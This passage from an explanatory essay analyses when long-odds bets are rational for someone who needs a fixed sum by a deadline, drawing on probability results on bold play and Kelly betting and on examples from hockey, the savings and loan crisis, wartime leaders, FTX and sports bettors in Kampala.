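but no strategy quite reaches it. To approach it, the gambler makes a series of very small bets, each at odds long enough that a single win reaches the target. A small stake s, measured as a fraction of the target, then wins with probability of about (1 − t)s/(1 − f). If it loses, the gambler tries again with slightly less money. Multiplying together the chances of losing each bet, until the money runs out, gives (1 − f)^(1 − t) as the chance of failure.

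Unlike the $100 bets on red, any one of these small bets can win all the money needed. In the *Rounders* case, the player could bet $143 on a single number, which pays 35 to 1 and would win the missing $5,000. If he loses, he bets $147 on the next spin to cover the loss as well, and keeps raising his bet this way after each loss. He has enough for 38 bets and can stake the remainder on a 39th. His chance of success is about 64.7%, compared with 63.1% for bold play on red, because he stakes only about $5,700 in total on average.

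According to Chen, Grigorescu and Shepp, a doctoral thesis by John Lou found that being able to choose the odds adds very little to the chance of success. This is true of the *Rounders* case, where it adds 1.6 percentage points. For the agent who needs a thousand times their money, it raises the chance only from 0.00058 to 0.00095, but that makes the rescue about 60% more likely. For such a distant target, Vardi's formula gives almost the same chance as staking the whole $1,000 on one bet, so the agent has no reason to split the stake.

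Most roulette wheels don't offer a bet at 999 to 1. By betting on single numbers, the agent could turn $1,000 into $36,000 with one win, then stake $27,543 to reach $1,000,000 with another. If the second bet loses, the agent still has $8,457 to bet. Bold play like this succeeds with a probability of about 0.00089, close to the 0.00095 for a single bet at 999 to 1.

### Growing debts and table limits

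Bold play can fail when the rules change, sometimes where it seems most clearly right. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos* (Chen, Shepp and colleagues, 2005) describes a Mr G who has $20,000 and owes a loan shark $100,000. The loan shark will kill him at dawn unless he repays in full. He may gamble in the loan shark's casino, which offers only one kind of bet, but the debt grows by a fixed proportion each time he bets.

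Mr G's growing debt gives him a reason to hurry, and therefore to bet boldly. Robert Chen had already proved that bold play is best for an even-money bet. But in 2004 Chen, Shepp and Zame found that it is not always best in an unfair game that pays more than even money. If a win pays r times the stake, bold play fails for some starting sums when the debt grows by a proportion between 1/r and r on every bet. At 2 to 1, the debt would have to grow by more than half on each bet, which is extreme even for a loan shark, but at 35 to 1, growth of 3% is enough.

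The 2005 paper confirmed part of a 2004 conjecture by proving that bold play remains best when the bet pays even money or less and wins no more than half the time. Outside those conditions, whether bold play is best can depend on exactly how much money the gambler has. Chen, Grigorescu and Shepp wrote in 2009 that nobody knew the best strategy in general.

The problem is easier if the shark offers every odds at the same house take. Grigorescu, Chen and Shepp (2006), in *Optimal Strategy for the Vardi Casino with Interest Payments*, show that a gambler below a certain fraction of the debt should stake everything on one bet that would clear it. If the debt grows by a proportion a on each bet, this fraction is

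(a + a²)/(a + t).

With a take of 5.26% and growth of 10%, the threshold is about 72% of the debt. Mr G has only 20% of what he owes, so he should stake all $20,000 at 4.5 to 1. This gives him about a 17% chance of ending up with $110,000, which is what he will owe after one bet. Someone who already held $80,000 should keep something back for another attempt. If the debt grew by 23% or more on each bet, even that person should stake everything at once.

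Most casinos limit the stake, which also matters. Suppose the target is $15,000, the limit is $4,500 and the gambler has $7,400. Bold play stakes the full $4,500. If this loses, $2,900 is left, and three wins in a row take the gambler to $5,800, $10,300 and $14,800, which is $200 short. With a first stake of $4,400, a loss would leave $3,000, and three wins would take the gambler to $6,000, $10,500 and exactly $15,000.

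Schweinsberg uses this kind of case to explain a result by Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth, who showed that under many limits bold play is not the best strategy when each bet is unlikely to win. The gambler then has to keep the number of wins they need as low as possible. Schweinsberg proved that when the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, bold play is not the best strategy in any unfair even-money game. Bold play is still best when the limit is exactly a third, a quarter, a fifth and so on of the target. In practice, it helps to check how many wins the gambler would still need after each possible stake, especially when a few dollars could add one more.

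Having time for only a limited number of bets has a similar effect. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (Yao, 2007) proves that bold play is still best under such a limit if the bet pays even money or less and wins no more than half the time. Otherwise, the limit can make another strategy better.

### Working for the money instead

Even the best bet may be a poor way to raise the money. Ross considers someone who can choose at every step between gambling and working, and who wants to reach a target sum in the shortest average time. A bet takes one unit of time, and earning a dollar takes a fixed number of units. If the game is fair or unfavourable to the gambler, the best strategy is always to work.

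Someone with i dollars who only works needs (N − i)c units of time to reach the target. A bet takes one unit of time and on average does not increase their money, so on average it does not reduce the remaining work and they lose at least the time spent betting. The same holds for every later bet, so no mixture of work and gambling is faster on average than work alone.

Suppose the *Rounders* debtor could earn $250 a day, and so make the missing $5,000 in 20 days. A $5,000 bet on red loses $263 on average, about a day's pay. If he has 20 days, he should work. But his debt is due the next day, and Ross's result concerns the average time to reach the target, not the chance of reaching it by a deadline. A day's work would leave him with $10,250, so he would still have to bet.

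Ross also considers someone who works only when broke and gambles at all other times. In an unfair game, this person reaches the target soonest by playing boldly, because bold play gives the best chance of success in each round and finishes the round quickly. Someone who insists on gambling should therefore avoid small stakes, but they would reach the target sooner by working.

### When the game favours the gambler

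All of this advice reverses when w is more than 1/2. In the equation for the chance of success, t is then negative, so the chance rises with the amount staked. Suppose the debtor finds an even-money bet that he wins 51% of the time. Bold play gives him a 68.0% chance of turning $10,000 into $15,000, while betting $100 at a time gives him a 98.4% chance.

If bets must be whole dollars, the best stake is $1, as both Ross and Siegrist show. If the casino accepts any stake, however small, no fixed stake is best, because a smaller one always gives a slightly better chance of reaching the target. Random's *Optimal Strategies*, a page from an online probability course, proves that a small enough fixed stake makes that chance as close to certainty as the gambler likes. A gambler who instead stakes a small enough fraction of their current money each time is certain to reach the target eventually,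 because they never go broke and their money grows in the long run.

A gambler may not know whether the game is in their favour. In *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974) found strategies that come close to the best possible chance of success whatever the win probability w is. This is plausible because someone who may stake any amount can learn about w from a long series of tiny bets at almost no cost, though a person with a bill due on Monday may not have time to do so.

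Small stakes are slow. The $100 bets at 51% take about 2,400 rounds on average. Downton gives a pace of 30 to 90 spins an hour for roulette, at which that many rounds would take at least 26 hours of continuous play. A gambler with a favourable bet and a deadline has to accept more risk to finish sooner.

### What Kelly betting maximises

The best-known rule for sizing favourable bets aims to make the gambler's money grow as fast as possible, not to reach a target sum. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, asked what fraction of their money a gambler should stake to achieve this if they can repeat the bet indefinitely. For an even-money bet, the answer can be derived in a few lines.

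Let k be the fraction staked each time. A win multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + k and a loss multiplies it by 1 − k. In a long series of bets, a share w of them win and 1 − w lose, so the average growth in the logarithm of the gambler's money per bet is

g(k) = w ln(1 + k) + (1 − w) ln(1 − k).

This is greatest where its slope is zero:

w/(1 + k) = (1 − w)/(1 − k).

Multiplying out gives k = 2w − 1. A gambler who wins 60% of the time should stake 20% of their money on each bet, and one who wins 51% of the time should stake 2%. Staking more makes the money grow more slowly. With a 60% win rate, a gambler who stakes 40% each time can expect their money to shrink slightly in the long run. A gambler who stakes everything each time will eventually lose it all.

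Kelly betting therefore maximises the long-run growth rate, or equivalently the expected logarithm of the gambler's money. In a favourable game, the gambler would maximise expected money by staking everything each time instead, but nearly all of that expected sum comes from a very unlikely unbroken run of wins. With enough bets, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who stakes any other fixed fraction. Ross cites a related result by Leo Breiman, that Kelly betting comes close to minimising the average time to reach a sufficiently large target sum.

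Many people stake less than Kelly's formula recommends because following it can bring large losses along the way. The essay *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* compares two gamblers who each make 100 bets with a 60% chance of winning. According to a commenter's exchange with the essayist, the gambler who stakes 20% of their money each time has a 9.3% chance of losing at least half of it, compared with 0.58% for the one who stakes 8%.

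None of this helps a debtor in an ordinary casino. For red at roulette, 2w − 1 is negative, so Kelly's advice is not to bet, which leaves him $5,000 short. That advice is sound for preserving money, but he needs a specific sum by a deadline.

Even with a favourable bet, Kelly betting may be too slow if the debt is due soon. Suppose he has $10,000, needs $15,000, and can make ten bets at 51% before the deadline. Kelly betting has him stake 2% of his money each time, so even if he wins all ten bets, he ends with only $10,000 × 1.02^10, or about $12,190. If he plays boldly, he reaches $15,000 about 68% of the time. At its long-run growth rate, Kelly betting would take about 2,000 bets to grow his money by the 50% he needs.

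Kelly betting saves money for later bets, where it can grow. After the deadline that money can no longer grow, and a debtor who falls short with $12,000 is no better off than one who finishes with nothing. The stakes therefore have to get larger as the deadline approaches.

### The village with the parasite

*Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* gives an example in which the stakes are lives instead of money. All 1,024 residents of a village have a parasite that is always fatal. A pharmacist will cure one resident, chosen at random, for each gold coin. The village has one gold coin. The pharmacist also offers a bet on a weighted coin that comes up heads 51% of the time. Heads doubles the village's money and tails loses it all, and the village may play as often as it likes.

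If the village buys one cure, each resident has a 1 in 1,024 chance of survival. If it bets everything until it has 1,024 coins or none, it needs ten heads in a row to save everyone. The probability of that is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840, so betting raises each resident's chance of survival by 22% and the expected number of survivors from 1 to 1.22. The essay uses this to argue that Kelly's growth rate is sometimes the wrong thing to maximise, because betting this way has a negative long-run growth rate but is still better for the residents than buying one cure.

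The arithmetic is right, but the example leaves open whether the village must stake everything each time. If it can choose its stake, a commenter points out, it should bet one coin at a time. The formula for small stakes then gives a chance of saving everyone of

(1 − 49/51)/(1 − (49/51)^1,024),

which is about 3.9%, or 1 in 25. This is more than thirty times as good as betting everything. The village still loses its only coin on the first flip 49% of the time. But once it has built up a few dozen coins, a favourable game is unlikely to take them all back, whereas a village that always bets everything can lose 512 coins on the last flip.

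If the village could also bet fractions of a coin and had unlimited time, its chance of saving everyone would approach certainty. In that case, the example supports caution. It supports betting everything only if the pharmacist refuses smaller bets or the residents have little time.

Time is likely to be short when everyone has a fatal parasite. When the one-coin strategy succeeds, it takes about 49,000 flips on average, or 34 days of nonstop flipping at one a minute. With time for only ten flips, the village can reach 1,024 coins only by staking everything on each one, as the essay's comments also note. The residents would then choose between saving one person for certain and a 1 in 840 chance of saving everyone.

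## When is failure tolerable, and who pays for it?

Even a well-placed long-odds bet will probably lose, so whether it is worth making depends heavily on how bad a loss would be. Zvi describes four situations in which people can sensibly stake far more than Kelly betting allows: when not winning is catastrophic, when losing is acceptable, when losing is impossible and when losing is inevitable. In all four, we have to ask how much worse off the agent would be after losing the bet than if they had never made it.

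### One test for four situations

Let W be the value of the agent's situation after a win, L its value after a loss and B the value of the baseline. If the chance of winning is p, the bet is worth making when pW + (1 − p)L is greater than B. This rearranges to

(B − L)/(W − B) < p/(1 − p).

The left side is the harm from losing divided by the benefit of winning. If Fred Smith had a one-in-five chance at blackjack, he could accept a loss up to a quarter as large as the gain from a win. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance can accept a loss only 1/999 as large as the gain. At very long odds, failure is therefore tolerable only if it does very little harm relative to the gain.

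The *Rounders* debtor faces catastrophe if he doesn't win, but that alone doesn't determine whether he should bet. If the mob will treat him the same way whether he brings $10,000 or nothing, B equals L and any chance of winning justifies the bet. If the mob would take $10,000 as part payment and give him another week, losing the money would leave him much worse off than keeping it.

Zvi's example of a case where losing is merely acceptable is the start of a career in sports betting. Zvi set aside a fixed sum, promised not to add to it, and bet recklessly until the money had doubled a few times. Zvi cut the stakes to a prudent level only after that, when the work was clearly worth the time. Careful betting with a small sum would have earned too little to pay for the hours, so B was barely above L. The limit has to cover more than money, because a failing project also uses up time, goodwill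 and emotional energy. Zvi let a start-up called MetaMed run on too long and regards this as an expensive mistake.

Zvi's phrase "losing is impossible" means that people cannot bet most of what they have, such as their health and friends. In the film *Defending Your Life*, a man spends over $2,000, a third of his money, to avoid a middle seat on a long flight. Zvi considers this poor value but not much of a risk. Zvi also says that in some families anyone with cash has to spend it or share it. A person who expects to lose their savings this way gives up little by betting them, and a win might be large enough to get them out of poverty. But the relatives who would have received the money lose something too, and that loss should be counted.

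The argument for betting because one will lose anyway is weaker. Zvi applies it to retirement, since people die whatever they do with their savings and nobody can know how much they will need. But a 70-year-old who loses everything may live another twenty years on government support, so B is far above L. Zvi accepts that running out of money would make those years miserable. In the comments, gjm objected that the essay criticises how people save without explaining what they should do instead. When a loss is inevitable, a bet risks little only if the loss will come soon and the agent has no good use for the money before then.

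### Contests where the margin doesn't matter

In some games the rules make B and L nearly equal for whoever is behind. In *Guess Who?*, a children's board game, each player tries to identify the other's secret character by asking yes-or-no questions to eliminate faces, and the first to get down to one face wins. Halving the remaining faces with each question takes the fewest turns on average, and many people assume it is always the best strategy.

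Nica (2015) proves in *Optimal Strategy in "Guess Who?"* that halving the remaining faces is best only for a player who is ahead or not too far behind. Suppose it is your turn and you have eight faces left while your opponent has two. If you halve your eight to four, your opponent asks about one of their two faces and wins whatever the answer is. If you ask about a single face instead, you have a 1/8 chance of winning at once. A wrong guess leaves you with seven faces instead of four, but you would have lost with four as well.

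The trailing player should still take no more risk than necessary. When that player has 16 faces left and the opponent has 4, halving the faces or asking about a single face wins 12.5% of the time if both players then play as well as possible. The best question picks out two faces and wins 15.6% of the time, because a "yes" puts the player ahead and is twice as likely as a correct guess at one face. Nica's general rule for a player who is far behind is to ask about a group whose size is the largest power of two below the opponent's number of faces.

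Ice hockey offers a similar choice with more at stake. A losing team can replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, leaving its net empty. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) used figures from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season to work out when a team should do this. With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Pulling the goalkeeper raises the losing team's chance to 1.97%, but raises its opponent's to 4.30%.

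On average, this loses the team more goals than it gains. But a team gets two points in the league table for a win and none for losing in normal time, whether by one goal or five. In the model, a draw at the end of normal time is worth 1.5 points, because the team is sure of one point and has an even chance of winning a second in overtime. A team that is one goal behind in the last ten seconds should pull its goalkeeper, because doing so triples its chance of a draw and conceding again would not change its points. Earlier in the game, conceding another goal also reduces its chance of recovering. Asness and Brown worked backwards from the final whistle in ten-second steps, comparing pulling the goalkeeper with leaving the goalkeeper in at each step.

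| Goals behind | Time left when the team should pull its goalkeeper |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes 10 seconds |
| 2 | 13 minutes |
| 3 | 23 minutes 40 seconds |
| 4 or more | Any time |

NHL coaches usually waited until about the last minute to pull the goalkeeper. The best policy gains a team about 0.05 points a game over never pulling the goalkeeper, or about four points over an 82-game season. Two teams that missed that season's play-offs would have made them with four more points.

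The exact times depend on simplifications, including evenly matched teams and constant scoring rates. In a more detailed simulation by Beaudoin and Swartz, which Asness and Brown discuss, the best time for a visiting team one goal behind to pull its goalie is with about three minutes left. But the conclusion that coaches wait too long is robust, because a sixth attacker would have to be 60% less effective than the figures indicate for one minute to be the right time.

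### Costs that a bettor can overlook

The coaches' caution makes more sense given what they personally stand to lose. A coach who pulls the goalkeeper at 0–2 with ten minutes left and loses 0–5 will face harsh criticism, while one who loses 1–2 in the usual way can say that the team played well. Asness and Brown argue that clubs reward coaches for appearing competent, and that people notice a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act. Losing 0–5 is no worse for the team than losing 1–2, but it is much worse for the coach, so the team takes too little risk.

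Reputation can also matter to an agent who bets only their own money. At very long odds, even a modest loss of this kind can decide whether the bet is worth making. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a rescue they value at $2 million more than the baseline. They can accept a loss of up to about $2,002, so a $1,000 stake is well within the limit. But if they would owe $300 in interest on a borrowed stake, and losing would also cost them $800 in missed work and damaged trust, the total is $2,100 and they should refuse.

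Failure may also end the chance to try again. Someone who spends their money on a 1 in 1,000 chance today, when the same money could buy a 1 in 500 chance next year, halves their odds of success. Nica compares the trailing player in *Guess Who?* to the Soviet Union in the race to the Moon, which launched its N1 rocket in February 1969 despite engineers' warnings and again that July, days before Apollo 11. Both launches failed, and the July explosion wrecked the launch pad. The next N1 did not fly for almost two years, a serious setback unless being first was all that mattered.

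The most damaging mistake is to underestimate the baseline, B, because this makes the loss look smaller and the gain look larger, biasing both halves of the test towards betting. Someone who already wants to bet can easily make this mistake, since "we have nothing to lose" is hard to disprove before the alternatives have had time to work.

### A bank with almost nothing of its own to lose

So far the person who chooses the bet has also borne most of the loss, but company law often puts some of the loss on others. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. This lets people invest in a business without risking their homes, but it also gives the owners of a nearly insolvent company a reason to take bad bets.

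Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and owes its depositors $99 million, which the government insures. The remaining $1 million belongs to the owners. They can keep the assets in safe loans that hold their value, or move everything into property loans that will be worth $120 million with probability 0.3 and $80 million with probability 0.7.

| | Value of assets | Owners receive | Insurer pays |
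|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | $100m | $1m | $0 |
| Property loans succeed (30%) | $120m | $21m | $0 |
| Property loans fail (70%) | $80m | $0 | $19m |
| Average for property loans | $92m | $6.3m | $13.3m |

The property loans lose $8 million on average, but the owners gain $5.3 million on average because the insurer bears most of the loss. By the test, a 30% chance of success makes the bet worthwhile for the owners, who risk $1 million to gain $20 million, but not for everyone combined, who risk $20 million for the same gain.

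If the same bank owed only $79 million, its owners would have $21 million of their own in it. The property loans would leave them with $13 million on average, so they would refuse. The temptation comes from the bank's weakness and is strongest when the owners' money has almost gone. Economists call yielding to this temptation "gambling for resurrection".

Ordinary lenders who foresee the problem can charge more interest or restrict what the borrower does with the money. Insured depositors have little reason to do either, because they get their money back even if the bank fails. In 1977 the economist Robert Merton showed that deposit insurance works like a put option, a contract that lets its holder sell something at a fixed price however far its value has fallen. A put option is worth more when the value of what it covers is more erratic, so a bank gains by taking more risk if it doesn't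 pay extra for its insurance.

### The savings and loan crisis

American regulators gave hundreds of insolvent lenders this opportunity in the 1980s. Savings and loan associations took deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed interest rates. When rates rose sharply, the associations had to pay depositors more than their old loans earned. By the end of 1982, 415 of them were insolvent, with $220 billion in assets, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The separate government fund that insured their deposits had $6.3 billion.

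The government let troubled savings and loan associations stay open and hoped that they would recover when interest rates fell. Regulators reduced the capital that owners had to provide, and new laws raised the limit on insured deposits from $40,000 to $100,000 and allowed riskier lending. An association started with $2 million could hold $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year, so the owners' money covered about 0.15% of the total.

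Between 1982 and 1985 the savings and loan industry's assets grew by 56%, more than twice as fast as banks' assets. Empire Savings, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million to over $300 million in two years and failed in March 1984. Associations invested in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the main cause of failures after 1982 was probably high-risk lending to property developers. Insolvent associations also offered higher interest to attract deposits, which forced sound banks in Texas to pay about half a percentage point more. The final cost was about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion.

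The rise from $25 billion to $160 billion overstates what gambling cost, since the later figure includes losses from a property slump and from associations that were still solvent in 1983. DeGennaro and Thomson's *Capital forbearance and thrifts* (1992) makes a closer comparison by following the 996 associations that fell short of capital standards at the end of the 1970s. Closing the failed ones late cost significantly more than closing them promptly would have. The regulators had in effect gambled too, since they could not afford to close the associations and waited for a recovery at the taxpayers' risk.

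Some owners may not have been trying to save their associations. Akerlof and Romer, in *Looting* (1993), distinguish gambling on success from going bankrupt for profit, in which owners pay themselves as much as they can and leave the debts to the government. The FDIC history shows how development loans made this possible. On a two-year loan of $1 million, an association could add the $240,000 of interest and a $40,000 fee to the amount it lent, then record the fee as income immediately. The borrower had not yet paid anything, but the reported profits could support dividends and high salaries. Unlike a gambler, a looter profits even if the project fails. Both leave large losses on risky loans, so we can't tell from their size which was more common.

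Most troubled banks do not behave this way either. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, cite a 2004 paper that treats such gambling as typical of distressed banks. In *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020), they tested this on American banks from 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the worst tenth for both its owners' capital and a standard measure of how close it was to failure.

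On average, these banks became safer over the following year. They sold assets, cut dividends and staff, and raised new capital. Even the banks that later failed shrank in the quarters before failing, although their losses used up their capital faster than they could replace it. Ben-David and colleagues point out that some banks may still have gambled, and that others might have cut their risks further without a safety net. Their first period also begins in 1985, after the savings and loan industry had grown fastest and regulators had started to tighten the rules. Overall, the evidence suggests that having little to lose leads to widespread gambling mainly when supervision is weak, as it was for savings and loan associations between 1982 and 1985.

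### Leaders who need a victory

Political leaders can also gamble when other people will bear most of the loss. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, study a leader who knows more than the voters about how a war is likely to go. Voters who cannot judge the leader's decisions may judge the result and remove anyone who loses. A leader whose war is going badly then has little to gain by ending it, while fighting on offers some chance of winning and staying in office. If the war is lost anyway, soldiers and civilians suffer most of the harm. The political scientist Sarah Croco finds that leaders who share the blame for a war are more inclined to prolong it.

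Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that this can happen even if voters know everything the leader knows. In a simplified version of their model, a war's result ranges from 0 (total defeat) to 100 (total victory), and the leader keeps power only if it reaches 60. If the likely result is 40, the leader will fall. A risky strategy with a two-thirds chance of 60 and a one-third chance of 0 also averages 40, so the country gains nothing on average, but the leader gets a two-in-three chance of staying in power.

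Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine attacks on merchant ships. Germany's rulers believed that only a profitable peace would let them avoid political reform or revolution, and they no longer expected to win one on land. Unrestricted attacks might force Britain to negotiate before American help arrived, but they would probably bring the United States into the war. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence. When he asked the admirals what would happen if they were wrong, they asked where Germany would be by autumn without the submarines.

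In their answer, the admirals assumed that Germany would fare very badly without the gamble. Two months later a revolution began in Russia, and Russia left the war within another year. Nobody can know what peace Germany could then have obtained with the United States still neutral, but its position would have been stronger than its leaders assumed. The United States declared war in April 1917. Losing the gamble left Germany worse off than a disappointing peace would have, though the men who chose to gamble might have lost power either way. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that one case cannot test the theory, but the records they quote fit it closely.

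### FTX and the customers' money

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, openly defended extreme risk-taking. He planned to give away most of his fortune, and he argued in interviews that someone with that plan should care about the expected number of dollars, because charities could put even billions to good use. In a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he was willing to accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it.

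Bankman-Fried also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm. Caroline Ellison, who ran it, testified at his trial in October 2023 that Alameda had taken billions of dollars of FTX customers' money on his instructions, to invest and to repay its lenders. She also said he was willing to flip a coin that would destroy the world on tails, if heads would make it more than twice as good. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried denied intending to defraud anyone. The jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

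The argument about charity, even if correct, applies only to money that the donor owns. If Alameda's investments succeeded, FTX customers would get back only what they had deposited, and if the investments failed, they could lose it. They were in the same position as the depositors in the bank example, but without a government insurer, and FTX had told them that their assets remained their own. Someone who is neutral about risk still has to count these losses. Even if the expected gain to charity had been larger than the customers' expected loss, the customers had not agreed to the bet.

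FTX's customers had borne the risk even though the bankruptcy managers eventually recovered a great deal. In October 2024, a court approved a plan that promised most customers more than the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX failed, though many cryptocurrencies had since risen far above their prices on that day. At the sentencing, Bankman-Fried's lawyers had already argued that customers would get their money back. Kaplan answered that a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins doesn't deserve a lighter sentence for repaying it out of the winnings.

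### When a failing firm should take the risk

A risky project can still be worth taking when a firm is failing. Suppose the property loans in the bank example had a 60% chance of success instead of 30%. The assets would then be worth $104 million on average, compared with $100 million in safe loans. The owners would gain $11.6 million and the insurer would lose $7.6 million, leaving a net gain of $4 million that a rule against all risk would prevent. A better rule would let the bank go ahead if the owners compensated the insurer, for example with a share of the profits.

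Owners of a firm deep in debt may refuse even projects that are certain to succeed, as the economist Stewart Myers pointed out in 1977 (noted by Ben-David and colleagues). Suppose a firm owes $99 million and has assets of $90 million. A project would cost the owners $5 million of new money and bring in $8 million. The firm would then have $98 million, but all of it would go to the lenders. The owners would lose their $5 million, so they refuse, even though the project would make a profit of $3 million. The lenders could solve this by forgiving part of the debt in return for the investment, and still come out ahead.

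The amount of risk is a poor guide to whether a failing firm is acting well. Judging that requires counting the gains and losses of everyone involved, and the people who would bear the losses should have a say where possible. Federal Express's creditors would probably have recovered little if the airline had stopped flying, so many of them might have agreed to Smith's bet, but he doesn't seem to have asked them.

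## Do people and animals in need take such bets?

Some people do bet because they need a lump sum, and the most detailed evidence comes from Uganda. *Gambling, Saving, and Lumpy Liquidity Needs* (Herskowitz, 2021) studied 1,708 men in Kampala who regularly bet on sports. They were self-employed, aged 18 to 40, and earned less than $50 a week. Interviewers visited 957 of them five times over two months and the other 751 once.

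### Sports bettors in Kampala

A bettor in Kampala predicts the results of several matches. The ticket pays only if every prediction is right, so adding matches lengthens the odds and raises the prize. A typical ticket costs $0.35 and has about a 0.35% chance of paying $55. Its expected value is $0.19, so the house keeps 45% of the stake on average, more than eight times its share on a roulette wheel.

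Most of the men (79%) said they bet mainly to get money, and only 15% said they did it for fun. The prize a man aimed for was typically about twice the largest expense he could meet without borrowing. Interviewers asked the men in the single-visit group how they would pay for a big purchase they had in mind. Nearly all mentioned saving, but a quarter also mentioned betting, about as many as mentioned any kind of credit.

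Winning made large purchases more likely among men who found it hard to save. Herskowitz compared weeks in which the same man won different amounts, allowing for the size and odds of his bets. When men who struggled to save won a week's income, their chance of buying something that cost at least that much rose by about 7 percentage points. Across the whole sample, men made such a purchase in 26% of weeks. Winnings had no clear effect on these purchases among men who were better at saving. The figures are rough because the men reported their own wins and spending.

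Crossley and colleagues found a similar pattern in British data on gambling wins, other windfalls and purchases of durable goods. Extra money raised these purchases more among gambling winners than among other people, but only among those who probably could not borrow. This would be expected if people gamble to afford indivisible goods. But someone who plays the lottery for fun may also spend a win on a new cooker, so the purchases don't prove that winners gambled in order to make them.

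Herskowitz therefore ran three experiments to see what changes the demand for bets. Interviewers offered each man a choice between betting tickets and cash close to the tickets' average payout. They had already filled in the tickets and did not let him see the predictions on them, which removed much of the fun.

In one experiment, randomly chosen men received a wooden box with a slot for coins, nailed shut so that they had to break it to get the money out. In a test a month later, the box reduced the share of men who took as many tickets as they could by about 14 percentage points, compared with an average of 47%. A combined measure of betting fell by 0.18 standard deviations, and by about 0.3 among men who had not owned such a box before. However, the men's own reports of their weekly betting hardly changed, so there is little evidence that the box reduced betting outside the test.

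In another experiment, just before offering the tickets, interviewers reminded some men of a large purchase they wanted to make. The reminder raised the share who took the maximum from 42% to about 49%. The effect was 11 percentage points among men who found saving hard and only 2 points among the others.

The last experiment helped men work out how much they could save each week. A quarter found they could save more than they had thought, and doing the exercise before the ticket offer made these men 44% less likely to take the maximum. This suggests that they didn't bet only for entertainment, because then finding they had money to spare should have made them want to bet more. About half the men learned they could save less than they had thought, which had no clear effect on their choices.

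Together, the experiments are good evidence that needing a lump sum causes some of the betting, though Herskowitz could not measure how much. Entertainment clearly matters too, since the men spent about 35% less in weeks with few major matches.

### Did the bets help?

For most of these men, saving would have worked better. On average, a bettor has to buy about 286 typical tickets, at a total cost of $100, to win $55 once. At the sample's average spending of $3.44 a week, that takes 29 weeks. Saving the same amount would produce $55 in 16 weeks.

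Betting is the better choice only if a man expects to lose more than 45% of what he saves. Some men may have expected losses close to that. More than half feared theft at home, and about 30% felt pressure from others to spend. Moneylenders charged about 50% interest on a six-month loan and could punish people who did not repay. But a cheap wooden box would have protected much of the money, and few of the men's planned purchases were emergencies. Most were things like clothes, furniture and stock for their businesses, which could wait 16 weeks.

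American state lotteries return more of the stake, about 70 cents per dollar, but people on low incomes spend a lot on them. *The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026) cites figures showing that, in states with lotteries, the average adult spends $600 a year on tickets in the poorest 1% of postcode areas and $150 in the richest 1%. These are averages for whole areas, so they do not show which residents buy the tickets or whether they have a particular expense in mind.

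At that rate of return, someone who spends $600 a year loses $180 of it on average. Large prizes also make it less likely that they will win the sum they need. Suppose they need $5,000 to clear a debt. If a lottery paid out its 70% return entirely in $5,000 prizes, they would have about an 8.4% chance of winning one each year. If it paid out entirely in $100 million jackpots, their chance would be about 1 in 240,000, and they would need only a tiny fraction of the prize. Real lotteries offer a mixture of prizes, but the jackpots that attract the most attention are the least suitable for clearing a small debt.

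Some buyers may also misjudge the odds. Herskowitz cites a study of American horse racing by Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers, who found that bettors favor long shots more because they misjudge the odds than because they want large payouts.

### Keeping the stake

Prize-linked savings accounts let people try for a long-odds prize and still withdraw everything they put in. Depositors give up some or all of their interest, which the bank uses to pay for prizes in a regular draw. Britain's Premium Bonds have worked this way since the 1950s.

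Suppose 10,000 people deposit $600 each and the money earns 3% a year. The bank can then pay out $180,000, or 36 prizes of $5,000. Each depositor has a 0.36% chance of winning and still has the $600 at the end of the year. Someone who adds $600 every year will have $5,000 in a little over eight years even if they never win.

Studies in several countries suggest that these accounts attract people who might otherwise gamble. Herskowitz cites two studies, one of them in Haiti, which found that the accounts appeal most to people with other financial constraints. Shawn Cole, Benjamin Iverson and Peter Tufano studied one such account in South Africa and found that customers who opened it increased their total savings by about 1% of their annual income.

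These accounts cannot replace a long-odds bet when the need is urgent, because the saver stakes only the interest. In the example, the lottery player has an 8.4% chance of getting $5,000 this year, and the saver has a 0.36% chance. The lottery is therefore more than twenty times as likely to help someone whose debt is due this year and who has no other use for the $600, but the account is much better for everyone else.

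### The starving bird

Biologists have studied the same choice in animals that need food. A small bird in winter must eat enough by dusk to survive the night, when it cannot feed. In 1981 the biologist David Stephens worked out how such a bird should choose between two food sources that give the same amount on average, one steady and the other variable. The answer became known as the energy-budget rule. The bird should choose the variable source if

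current reserves + average gain per hour × hours left < reserves needed at dusk,

and the steady one if the left side is larger. In other words, a bird that would starve on the average return should gamble.

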